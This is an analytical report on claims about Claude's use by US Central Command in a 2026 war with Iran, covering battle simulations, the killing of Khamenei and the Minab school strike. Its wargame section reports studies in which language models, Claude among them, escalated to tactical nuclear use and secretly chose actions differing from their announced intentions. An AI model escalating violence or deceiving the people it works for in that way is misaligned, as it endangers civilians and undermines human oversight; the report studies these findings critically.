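"Simulating battle scenarios" is the last of the three tasks in the Wall Street Journal's list and the least explained. The newspaper's unnamed sources gave no example. Nobody has published a scenario that CENTCOM ran with Claude, an answer Claude gave, or a decision that followed from one. The Soufan Center, a security research group, acknowledged in its 3 March briefing, *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026), that the details were not public.

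The Soufan Center and the Indian news site Firstpost placed the simulations before the attack, a detail missing from the Journal's sentence. That timing is a plausible guess, since planners mostly explore scenarios before a battle.

The closest thing to on-the-record confirmation is Amodei's list of military uses of Claude, which included modeling and simulation. He was describing military use in general, so his statement makes the Journal's claim more believable but doesn't show what CENTCOM did.

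### Three possible meanings

The phrase could refer to a numerical model of weapons and defenses. Suppose Iran fires 20 missiles at an American base, and the defenders fire two interceptors at each. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting, a missile gets past both 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). On average 0.8 missiles get through, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 percent. If the interceptors hit only 70 percent of the time, the average rises to 1.8 missiles and the chance to 85 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why such models are useful and how much the results depend on the inputs. A serious model also includes radar coverage, terrain and ammunition, and runs thousands of times with random variation.

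A language model is a poor substitute for that calculation, but it can write the program, take the inputs from reports and explain the results. Emil Michael said in March that Claude "has a good use case on coding", according to CSIS, which adds that nobody has said publicly whether the government uses Claude to write Maven's own software. *IFPV* (2026) describes a research system in which language-model agents draft a military plan and a simulation tests it. Its plans succeeded 19.4 percent more often than plans that a language model wrote in a single step. A simulation is more likely than another reading of the text to reveal that a well-written plan is impossible to carry out.

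The Journal's sources may instead have meant a wargame, in which players take opposing sides and an umpire works out the results of each move. Claude could play Iran's leaders, read that American aircraft had destroyed a radar network, and choose a response. As *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out, planners can run many more games this way than with human players. But games with the same model are not independent, because a model that is wrong about how Iran's leaders think may repeat the mistake in every game.

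The remaining possibility is generating and comparing courses of action. An officer gives the model the aim, the available forces and the enemy's positions, and the model drafts several plans and lists the advantages and risks of each. COA-GPT, a research system Goecks and Waytowich presented in 2024, does this within seconds from text or images, according to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025).

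Course-of-action planning overlaps with wargaming because staff officers "wargame" their own plans, working through the enemy's likely reaction to each step and how they would answer it. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) cites research software built to support this stage of planning. An officer who asked Claude how Iran might respond if American forces hit its air defenses first could reasonably call that simulating a battle scenario, even if no program calculated losses and no model played a side.

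### What Palantir has shown

The closest public example is a Palantir demonstration for NATO, which bought its own version of Maven in March 2025, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), a notice from the alliance's technology agency, NCIA. In the demonstration, which WIRED described, a tool running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rather than Claude produces five courses of action from a map. The demonstration is evidence of what Palantir builds around language models. Claude could have done the same job in CENTCOM's version of Maven, but the demonstration doesn't show that officers used Claude that way.

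NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* summarizes another example from WIRED's reporting, one that closely resembles the fictional battle in Palantir's 2023 demonstration. The chatbot proposes courses of action that include an airstrike, long-range artillery and a ground team. After someone chooses a plan, the software generates routes for the troops and assigns equipment to jam enemy communications.

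Course-of-action planning fits the known software best. Palantir's list of Maven's main capabilities, which CSIS reviewed, includes "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" but no combat simulator. But the list is incomplete, and officers could have used Claude to help them run the military's simulation programs outside Maven. Amodei also named operational planning separately from modeling and simulation, which is a small reason to think the Journal's phrase meant more than drafting plans.

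### How language models behave in crisis games

Researchers have mostly tested language models as players in wargames, a use that nobody has reported at CENTCOM. Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early experiment, in which five models, including Claude 2, played national leaders in a simulated 14-day crisis with 27 possible actions. All five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally took violent or nuclear action, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Claude 2 was several generations old by the time of the Iran war, so newer experiments are a better guide.

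Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each player forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to imitate accidents.

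| Highest level reached, as a share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least nuclear signaling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| At least use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| At least a threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of the accident rule. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions.

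Claude won all six of its open-ended games against the other models but lost four of its six games with deadlines. GPT-5.2 was restrained without a deadline but used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

King's College London announced the results of Payne's study on 27 February 2026, the day before the bombing of Iran began, under the headline *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises*. The headline understates the results, because Payne's paper reports that at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of games, the same share in which both sides made nuclear signals.

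The scripts partly explain these rates. Some included the line "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage. The games also had winners and losers, and a player who fell far enough behind lost outright. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial".

A Claude model looked much more cautious in a study by CSIS and Scale AI. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 short scenarios as multiple-choice questions. They varied the decision-maker's country and some of the wording, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose to use nuclear weapons. When asked how strongly to intervene against another country's nuclear program, a problem the United States has long faced with Iran, Claude recommended no intervention 48 percent of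 the time, more than any other model. It chose the strongest intervention in less than 1 percent of answers.

The newer version of Claude may account for some of the difference from Payne's results. But the studies also used different setups. Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation at a time, whereas Payne put the model into a long contest with an opponent that kept attacking. How readily Claude escalates seems to depend heavily on the setup of the exercise. A planner who wrote an urgent scenario with a deadline might get more aggressive plans without noticing why.

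Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. The figure was 47 percent for Claude, 72 percent for Gemini and 25 percent for DeepSeek. On 17 percent of those questions, Claude chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers reordered the options each time and used a setting that allows random variation, so a tool set to allow less variation might be more consistent. Still, an officer who asked only once could not tell whether the answer was typical.

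In the experiment closest in subject to the Iran war, *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options that university students had received in four simulations. One concerned the Middle East, with Israel and Iran following a script. Across the simulations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the same choice as the students 53 percent of the time in the first round but only 26 percent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would match 17 to 33 percent of the time, about as often as Claude did in the second round. The students were not experts and may have chosen badly, but the result is a reason not to use a model to predict how people will act several moves into a crisis.

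Both the students and all six models chose more severe actions in the second round. Solopova and colleagues found that the models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, with little adversarial reasoning. They suggest this could limit a model's ability to represent leaders who think mainly about power, which would be a serious weakness when simulating Iran's government. The models in Payne's study, by contrast, reasoned at length about deception and dominance. The setup seems to affect the models' reasoning as well as their choices.

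### From the game to the planning staff

These experiments are a weak guide to how the same model would arrange strikes on missile launchers, because they simulated a game between two nuclear powers in which the model chose the moves itself. A staff officer who asks Claude for five plans can discard all of them, combine two or ask again. CENTCOM was also planning an air campaign against a country without nuclear weapons, and the president decided whether to attack.

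Inconsistency also matters less in this kind of work, because an officer who wants alternatives may be glad that a second request produces different ones. It becomes a problem if the officer asks which plan is best and the answer changes between requests. Jensen and colleagues add that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic models they tested, and should be evaluated separately. Nobody has published such an evaluation for Claude in Maven.

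*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of staff work because it starts from documents. It gave 20 models ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents such as orders, intelligence reports and legal annexes. The models had to write a mission analysis, in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a course of action. Another model graded the results against 1,257 requirements that military planning experts wrote.

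The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 percent of the requirements. Claude Opus 5 came third on a score that weighted the requirements by importance, though the leading models were too close to separate reliably. Overall, the models' briefs included 58 percent of the required points that a single document stated outright but only 33 percent of those the model had to infer. The models were especially weak at working out what information the commander still needed and which decisions lay ahead. About six in ten failures were omissions. A safety filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs mid-sentence, although the versions of Claude that Anthropic adapts for the military may not have the same filter.

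These models were probably newer than anything CENTCOM had in February, so its version of Claude may have done worse. But officers could have given it better instructions and corrected its drafts. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison, so 62 percent could be above or below what a real staff achieves. They note that a planning team needs a week or more to write a brief. A staff might therefore reasonably accept an incomplete draft produced in minutes, if somebody then checks it for omissions.

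An omission at this stage also affects every plan that follows. The Soufan Center reported that Iranian retaliation hit an Amazon data center in the United Arab Emirates within days of the first strikes. If a mission analysis did not mention that Iran might attack commercial computing sites, all five courses of action built on it could leave those sites undefended, and comparing the five would not reveal the gap. If CENTCOM kept its scenarios, its staff could now check whether any of them included such an attack.

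## The claim that Claude helped find Khamenei

The Wall Street Journal's list of Claude's tasks does not include finding a particular person. But within two days of the first strikes, outlets in several countries connected Claude with the killing of Ali Khamenei, who had ruled Iran for more than 36 years. The strongest version of the claim is that Claude helped locate him.

Arab media supposedly made the claim too, but searches in Arabic turn up no original report, so its date, wording and source can't be assessed. A report may still exist, because searches don't cover all Arabic news. Noon Post's *How AI Is Powering U.S. Strikes on Iran* (2026), from an outlet that publishes in Arabic and English, describes at length how Claude ranked targets but does not connect Claude with Khamenei.

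### How the CIA and Israel found him

The location of Khamenei's official compound was publicly known. ASL19's *How Was Ali Khamenei Killed?* (2026), a page written to counter misinformation, identifies the compound as the Beit-e Rahbari in Tehran's Pasteur district. The attackers mainly needed to know when he would be there, preferably with his commanders.

The New York Times published the most detailed early account, *The CIA helped pinpoint a gathering of Iranian leaders. Then Israel struck*, by Barnes, Bergman and colleagues. It cites people familiar with the operation who said that the CIA had tracked Khamenei for months and grown more confident about his locations and habits. The agency then learned that senior officials would meet at the compound on Saturday morning and that he would be there. It passed this "high fidelity" intelligence to Israel. The US and Israel had planned to attack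 at night but switched to the morning, partly to strike during the meeting.

Israeli jets took off around 6 a.m. Israeli time, and their missiles hit the compound at about 9:40 a.m. Tehran time. The security officials were in one building and Khamenei was in another nearby. A former American official told the Times that the intelligence came from the same network the United States had relied on in June 2025, when Trump said he knew where Khamenei was hiding. During the 12-day war that month, American agencies had also learned how Khamenei and the Revolutionary Guard moved and communicated under pressure.

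The Times article mentions neither Claude nor AI. The White House and the CIA declined to comment for it. Trump had already given American intelligence some credit, writing in a post quoted in Axios' *Iranian state media confirms Supreme Leader Khamenei is dead* (2026) that Khamenei "was unable to avoid our Intelligence and Highly Sophisticated Tracking Systems". He didn't name a system, and the phrase fits satellites or phone interception at least as well as a language model.

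The Financial Times also reported that Israel had hacked Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier. One camera showed where Khamenei's bodyguards parked, according to SecurityWorldMarket's summary of that report, *How Israel used Tehran’s traffic cameras to target Khamenei* (2026). Israeli intelligence compiled profiles of the guards with their addresses, work schedules and the people they protected. The Associated Press later cited two anonymous sources of its own, an intelligence official familiar with the operation and another person briefed on it, who confirmed that hacked cameras had played a part alongside other intelligence methods. Arab Times published a shortened version of the AP story as *AI and Hacked Cameras Enabled Israel to Locate Khamenei* (2026).

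Watching parked cars can help reveal a meeting, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose four of Khamenei's advisers each visit the compound on one morning in ten, for unrelated reasons. All four would be there by chance on one morning in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the cameras show all four teams of bodyguards arriving within an hour, a meeting is a far better explanation than coincidence. Software can notice this without a language model, but it has to recognize cars or faces and count how often they appear together.

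Cameras can only show people who have already arrived, though. The jets left at about 7:30 a.m. Tehran time, roughly two hours before the missiles hit, and the two governments had already decided on a morning attack. They must have learned of the meeting in advance, more likely from an informer or an intercepted message than from a street camera. If a language model helped at all, it probably helped with this kind of material, because intercepted messages have to be translated and read.

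### Israel's part and its own AI

On 30 March the Washington Post published an account that gives Israel most of the credit. The article, which also appeared as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*, relies on interviews with unnamed senior security officials. When American and Israeli commanders divided up the targets before the war, Israel took on killing Iran's leaders. A senior Israeli official explained, "There was a need to target them. And we could do it." American officials said the division reflected what each side was good at, not any legal obstacle on the American side.

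Israeli officials told the Post that their services had followed meetings of Khamenei and his closest advisers, the "Group of Five", for much of the past year. The group met almost every week. Israel had considered attacking it before the June 2025 war but held back because it had agreed with the United States to put Iran's nuclear program first.

Israel's information came from recruited insiders and from hacked phones, cameras and payment systems. Its hackers also reached Iranian security databases that listed leaders' fallback locations in a crisis. Iran had routed the country's communications through a few central hubs so that it could shut down the internet. This made some of the spying easier, because anyone who broke into a hub could collect messages from guards, advisers and relatives in one place.

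A new, classified AI platform searches all this material for clues to the leaders' lives and movements. Israeli officials called it one of the most consequential advances in espionage of the past decade. ABC15's *Hacked traffic cameras* quotes an Israeli source who described an AI-powered "target production machine" that processes huge amounts of data. Neither description identifies the platform's maker or the models it runs on.

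Israel also had several older systems, which Noon Post describes. Lavender learns from data on known individuals and proposes people in Gaza with similar patterns as targets. Habsora proposes buildings. "Where's Daddy?" detects when a targeted person has gone home, which is the closest of the three to finding Khamenei. No source says that Israel used it on him, and it may have been little help because his home was well known.

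The Times credits the CIA with learning of the meeting, while the Post writes that Israel obtained intelligence that the meeting had moved from the evening to the morning. Both services may have found out, or each newspaper's sources may have emphasized their own side's work. Officials also have reasons to shape such a story. If a spy agency had an informer close to Khamenei, it would want Iran to blame its own traffic cameras or a very capable AI platform instead.

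The platform can also be wrong, if Israel used it for later attacks. In early March Israel bombed the building in Qom where dozens of clerics were expected to discuss Khamenei's successor, but they were meeting online. An Israeli official later said the aim was to prevent the meeting, not to kill the clerics.

The division of labor between the US and Israel seriously weakens the claim that Claude helped find Khamenei. The Journal's sources were describing CENTCOM's use of Claude, but Israel was responsible for killing Khamenei. Even if Claude had proposed every American target on the first day, that would not show it had anything to do with finding him.

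### How the claim could have grown

The Journal's 28 February report described CENTCOM's general use of Claude and did not connect it with Khamenei. The Times published its account of the CIA's tracking of him at almost the same time, and several outlets combined the two stories in one article.

i24NEWS's *CIA intel on Khamenei's location helped Israel time the strike*, from an Israeli broadcaster, summarizes the Times report alone and does not mention Claude. By contrast, Free Russia Forum's *NYT and WSJ* (2026), published on 2 March, joins the two reports in its headline: "CIA tracked Khamenei for months; AI used in the strike". Each half has a source. But the Journal was writing about an attack on the whole country, and after a clause about Khamenei, "the strike" sounds like the one that killed him.

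*CIA intel guided strikes that killed Iran supreme leader*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet Daily News, has the same ambiguity in its text. After several paragraphs about the attack on the compound, it adds that the Journal "also reported that the strike was executed with the help of 'Claude'". It also changes the Journal's "target identification" to "target selection". An analyst who identifies a building as a missile store has not yet selected it for attack, so the new phrase gives Claude a larger role.

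*Israel and US Used Anthropic's Claude and CIA Intelligence*, published jointly by the Jewish newspaper The Algemeiner and i24, states outright that Israel and the United States used an AI system and CIA intelligence "to help plan and time their joint strike on Iranian leadership". This makes Israel a user of Claude and timing the strike one of Claude's tasks. The article cites the Journal and the Times for this sentence, but the Journal had written about American commands and the Times had not mentioned AI.

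Translation may have contributed. The Algemeiner quotes the phrase "battle scenario simulations", but Olson quotes the Journal's words as "simulating battle scenarios". The Algemeiner's quotation from an Israeli official also differs from the version in the Times, though the meaning is close. Text often changes in this way when it is translated into another language and back. A translator choosing between "the attack" and "the strike" could unintentionally narrow the Journal's claim.

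*US military used Claude AI in Iran strikes*, published by the Israeli site All Israel News, goes further and says that Claude "allegedly played a key role in targeting Ayatollah Ali Khamenei" and dozens of other officials. It cites the Journal and Axios, but neither had made this allegation. Axios had reported only that the military used Claude to support the operation. The article is also unreliable about the phase-out of Claude. It says that Trump and Hegseth "emphasized" that use of Claude would continue "for the ongoing military operation", but their posts announcing the phase-out came the day before the operation began and did not mention the operation.

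On 2 March, Top Indian News published *AI-Powered Strike on Iran* (2026) with the claim "US-Israel Allegedly Used Claude to Target Khamenei" in its headline. The article says the Journal reported that Claude "helped a lot" in the attack.

The AI Now Institute's *Iran and AI on the Battlefield* uses wording that is easier to defend. It states that Claude was used "during the attack that killed" Khamenei, and describes that attack as strikes on nearly 900 targets in 12 hours. If "the attack" means the entire opening bombardment, the sentence agrees with what the Journal and Axios reported. But someone who remembers only the first half of the sentence will probably think Claude helped kill Khamenei.

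The most elaborate version appeared as early as 1 March on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. *Unveiling the first high-level assassination operation led by AI* (Xia, 2026) describes Claude reading thousands of hours of intercepted Persian communications. Analysts supposedly asked it for Khamenei's most likely escape route and received a chart of probabilities. Xia cites unspecified "declassified documents" for part of this. Xia also credits the Journal with reporting that AI had become "the true decision-maker, tracker, and executor", but the Journal's item of 28 February contains nothing like that.

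Xia's details also conflict with the accounts based on officials. Xia puts Khamenei in a command post deep underground and sets the scene in Shemiran, a northern district. The Times places the compound in the center of Tehran, and Israeli officials told the Post that he was on an aboveground floor of his residence. Xia attributes the strike to swarms of American drones, but both newspapers describe missiles from Israeli jets. Some of the article's background is accurate, such as Claude's presence on classified networks, and that accuracy may make the rest more convincing than it should be.

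A similar story appears in the public monitor of AI incidents run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). According to the entry *AI-Orchestrated Strike Kills Iranian Leader in Tehran*, a group of AI systems including Claude, Palantir's Gotham and platforms from the weapons company Anduril "orchestrated" the operation and "autonomously integrated intelligence, disabled defenses, and directed lethal drone strikes".

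That would be extraordinary, and a clear case of what Anthropic had refused to permit. But the entry is labeled "AI generated" and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. It names the same three companies as Xia's article but does not identify its source, so the overlap may be a coincidence. Its account of drone strikes is as hard to reconcile with the reporting in the Times and the Post as Xia's is.

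The monitor has another AI-generated entry on the killing, dated 3 March. The OECD's *AI-Driven Surveillance Enables Assassination of Iran's Supreme Leader* (2026) describes Israeli and American intelligence agencies tracking Khamenei with hacked cameras and data analysis. In this account, people are in charge and AI is one of their tools. Anyone who cites the monitor as proof that Claude orchestrated the killing has to explain why this entry should count for less.

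These articles did not necessarily appear in order of how strong their claims were, and none of this proves that one outlet copied another. Several writers could easily have misread the Journal independently. Khamenei's death was the main news of the day and Claude was the surprising detail, so a writer short of space had good reason to mention both in one sentence.

### Whether Claude could have had a smaller part

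Claude may still have helped with the search. Anthropic's 2024 partnership with Palantir and Amazon offered the model to intelligence agencies as well as the military, so CIA analysts may have had access to it. Months of tracking would have produced a lot of Persian text, and a language model could translate intercepted messages, pick out those that mention a meeting and summarize them for an analyst. Noon Post reports that unnamed analysts think American translation tools may have sped up work on intercepted messages, though it does not name Claude as one of those tools.

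The Journal's report does little to support the claim because it concerns military commands, and the CIA is a separate civilian agency. The claim requires both that an analyst used Claude on material about Khamenei's whereabouts and that the result affected what the CIA told Israel, and no source has reported either.

According to the Post, CENTCOM and Israeli officers had built the strike on the Group of Five into their joint war plan. If CENTCOM's staff used Claude anywhere in that plan, then Claude helped with a campaign that included the killing, in the same broad sense that the software that scheduled the refueling aircraft did. The reporting on CENTCOM could support that claim, but not the much stronger claim that Claude helped find Khamenei.

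CBS News could not determine whether Israel also used Claude. The Post's sources credited their own classified platform, which could in principle contain any company's language model, including Claude, but that is speculation. The Algemeiner's headline is not evidence that Israel used Claude, because neither of the reports The Algemeiner cites says so.

The better accounts don't mention Claude, which counts somewhat against the claim. The Times's omission is weaker evidence because its article was about intelligence agencies and a meeting, and its sources had no particular reason to mention the software analysts used. The Post's omission is stronger evidence because its article is about how AI helped to find Iran's leaders. Even so, its Israeli sources may not have known which programs the CIA used, and they had little reason to share the credit with an American company.

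There is currently no good reason to believe that Claude helped find Khamenei. The outlets that connect Claude with the search cite newspapers that did not report it, or cite nothing that a reader can check. No agency has denied using Claude to find him, but agencies that decline to discuss an operation do not usually deny individual details of it. The lack of a denial is equally consistent with ChatGPT having found him, or with no language model having been involved.

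## The Minab school strike and the question of Claude's part in it

On the morning of 28 February, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Staff had heard that the war had begun and were phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, gathered accounts from survivors and relatives. Many parents said that half an hour or less passed between the call and the explosions. An injured teacher said the first missile hit at about 11:16 a.m. and the second less than a minute later. According to a Red Crescent doctor, the second hit the area where staff had taken pupils to shelter from the first.

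The missiles were almost certainly American. A video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school that day, and neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. President Trump first blamed Iran. In July he accepted that an American mistake was possible, but suggested that pictures of missile fragments at the site might be "AI generated".

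### The death toll

Iranian officials revised their count several times, and Airwars later made its own.

| Date (2026) | Killed | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 51 students | Governor of Minab |
| 1 March | 149 students | Iran's education ministry |
| By 11 March | At least 175 people | Iranian officials and state media |
| 9 April | 156 people, including 120 students | Minab's prosecutor |
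| 8 October | At least 157 people, including 123 children | Airwars |

The last two figures are the most reliable. The prosecutor's count came after DNA testing and included 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a fetus. Airwars identified by name all 157 people it counted as dead. Foreign reporters could not easily check the early figures, and AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) notes that the agency could not reach the site.

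The higher numbers kept circulating. In July, CNN cited Iranian state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, although the prosecutor had described 168 as the earlier total for everyone killed. Most reports also say the school was for girls, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead students. Boys had classrooms on the ground floor and girls on the floor above.

### How a school stayed on the target list

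The building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base. Satellite images examined by the Times show that it was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the wall to 2015 and mentions a play area visible on Google Earth by 2017.

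The American record of the building did not change. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of possible targets and assigns an agency to keep each entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that either the DIA or CENTCOM's intelligence staff was probably responsible for this entry. According to the Times, the DIA had focused on Iran's missiles and other countries, and had not treated Iran's navy as a priority. Trump then made the navy one of the main targets of the war, so planners needed records that had probably received little attention for years.

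In 2019 an analyst noted that the site appeared to have become a school, but recorded this in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the target database. Analysts looked at the site several more times, but nobody corrected the database entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes these findings from a Los Angeles Times report. It describes the database as a 1980s system that relies heavily on manual updates. The database's automated replacement is years late.

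Before the strike, the DIA passed the site to CENTCOM with a code that marked it as military, and CENTCOM officers worked out the coordinates from the old data. The Post's sources differ on what planners believed they were hitting. One said the building was an approved target, identified as a factory. Another knew that an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but could not say whether the missile had hit the wrong place.

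The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. Pictures from about 2019 would already have shown the fence, the entrances and the sports field. If the imagery was that old, its age does not explain the mistake, and somebody must have missed those features or trusted the label without looking.

### The check that should have caught it

CENTCOM's officers are responsible for checking what the DIA sends them. According to the Times, when the data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify the target with newer material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes another review in the last 24 to 48 hours before an attack, when people recheck the targets and can ask for a computer comparison of old and new images.

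There is also a formal process called target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. It is optional, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether CENTCOM used it.

Comparing a recent satellite image with one from 2013 would probably have been enough to stop the strike. An internet search might also have been enough, since the school had its own website (Reuters, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on such outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians.

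CNN's sources said that the software used to develop targets displayed alerts that the intelligence was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the alerts. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, Cohen quotes two of the sources as saying the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

An old database entry labels a building as military, an officer takes its position from the entry, a commander approves the strike and a ship fires a missile. None of these steps needs a language model, and everyone can assume that somebody earlier did the checking. The United States made much the same mistake in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified it. The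 CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

Claude could have passed the error along by repeating the word "military" in a summary of the site. It could also have caught the error if someone had given it the 2019 note and asked whether civilians used the building. No published account shows that anyone at CENTCOM used Claude in either way for this target.

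### Whether AI chose the school

People arguing about the Minab strike often conflate three claims: that AI chose the school, that AI made the campaign too fast for proper checking, and that the data was wrong regardless of what software the military used. AI is the source of the error only in the first claim.

The earliest support for it is a 6 March report in This Week in Worcester, a local outlet. AI Productivity's *Pentagon Investigates Whether AI Targeting Error Led to Iran School Bombing* repeats the outlet's claim that an AI program flagged the school's position from archived intelligence, but says the details are limited. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack*, does not support the claim, because it says that how Claude was used is uncertain and cites no evidence that Claude was used in the school strike.

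The Post provides a better argument for the claim. It reported that Maven had identified targets for the operation and that planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. A person familiar with the planning did not know whether the school was among them, so the claim is possible. But a former senior defense official told the newspaper that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list, since the United States had been preparing for a war with Iran for decades.

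According to the Times, investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, and officials said new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. They thought it was probably an ordinary human mistake. The officials were speaking less than two weeks after the strike, before the investigation was finished, but the investigators could question the people involved, which nobody outside the military could do. The Times also wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets", although it helps to identify points of interest.

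Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the people who build target lists. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. That seems too generous to AI, because a program that relied on the target database would have found the same wrong label. Military Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Comparing two pictures of a known building is a different task, but the figures give little reason to assume the software would have noticed the school.

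The weaker claim that AI handled the target without choosing it is harder to dismiss. Maven could have ranked the site or put it on a commander's screen even if an analyst had added it to the database 15 years ago. Nobody has reported where the school stood in any ranking, or whether Claude summarized its record.

### Whether speed left too little time

Three people familiar with military vetting told the Post that the campaign's speed and scale may have kept older targets from getting a fresh review. Another thought the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the DIA's analysts at CENTCOM. In The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Noah Sylvia of RUSI said the faster tempo increased the pressure on commanders to create targets quickly.

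The Turkish outlet Harici gives a more specific account, in which analysts on a shortened schedule first updated the records of moving targets and of places that immediately threatened American forces. They left fixed sites, including the one near the school, for later.

That order makes sense for protecting troops, but it also means commanders could have postponed the strike on the naval base until somebody had looked at a new image. The base is a fixed site and would still have been there on the third or fourth day.

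There was also time to catch the error. The record had been wrong for about ten years, and the analyst's note was almost seven years old. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), 25 Democratic senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. A few dozen people could have given each first-day target a half-hour review in far less time.

Cuts to civilian-protection staff probably mattered too. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Officials said the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. The department's leaders chose to make these cuts, which no software required.

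AI probably made the problem worse by allowing a smaller staff to prepare a very long list of targets. If the list had been 100 targets long, CENTCOM might have rechecked them all. But commanders decided how many targets to hit on the first day and which warnings to override, so "AI-driven" is the weakest part of this claim. The evidence that people hurried is fairly strong.

In September, Bloomberg published an investigation that attributed a larger role to AI than officials had in March. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter openly hostile to the administration, summarizes the investigation. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review reportedly listed overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery and staff cuts. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly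 US Strike* (2026) identifies the AI as Palantir's system and does not mention Claude in its headline or summary. Both headlines present one of several causes as the whole explanation and an unreleased review as the Pentagon's public position.

"Overreliance" could mean that officers assumed anything on Maven's screen was up to date. That would fit both the September report and the earlier view that human error was to blame, because trusting a screen too much is a human error, though the software's design may have encouraged it. If the review's findings match these accounts, they are the best evidence so far that AI contributed to the strike, but they don't connect Claude to it.

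### Whether the data would have failed anyway

Kevin Baker argued in the Guardian that the attention to Claude was a distraction. In Baker's account, people failed to update a database, and other people had built a targeting system fast enough to make that failure deadly. Only the point about the database is independent of the targeting software. The point about the targeting system is close to the claim about speed, though Baker holds the system's designers responsible.

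Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the civilian protection center, said in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* that nobody had checked whether a target based on decade-old data was still military or had civilians in it. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do the work.

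This view has the strongest evidence of the three. The wrong label was in place years before Claude was added to Maven, and the 2019 note shows that the military had the right information and failed to pass it on. But this evidence does not entirely excuse Maven, because Maven is meant to combine scattered intelligence and the most important remark was in a tool that planners did not see. The published accounts don't explain whether Maven could have read that remark.

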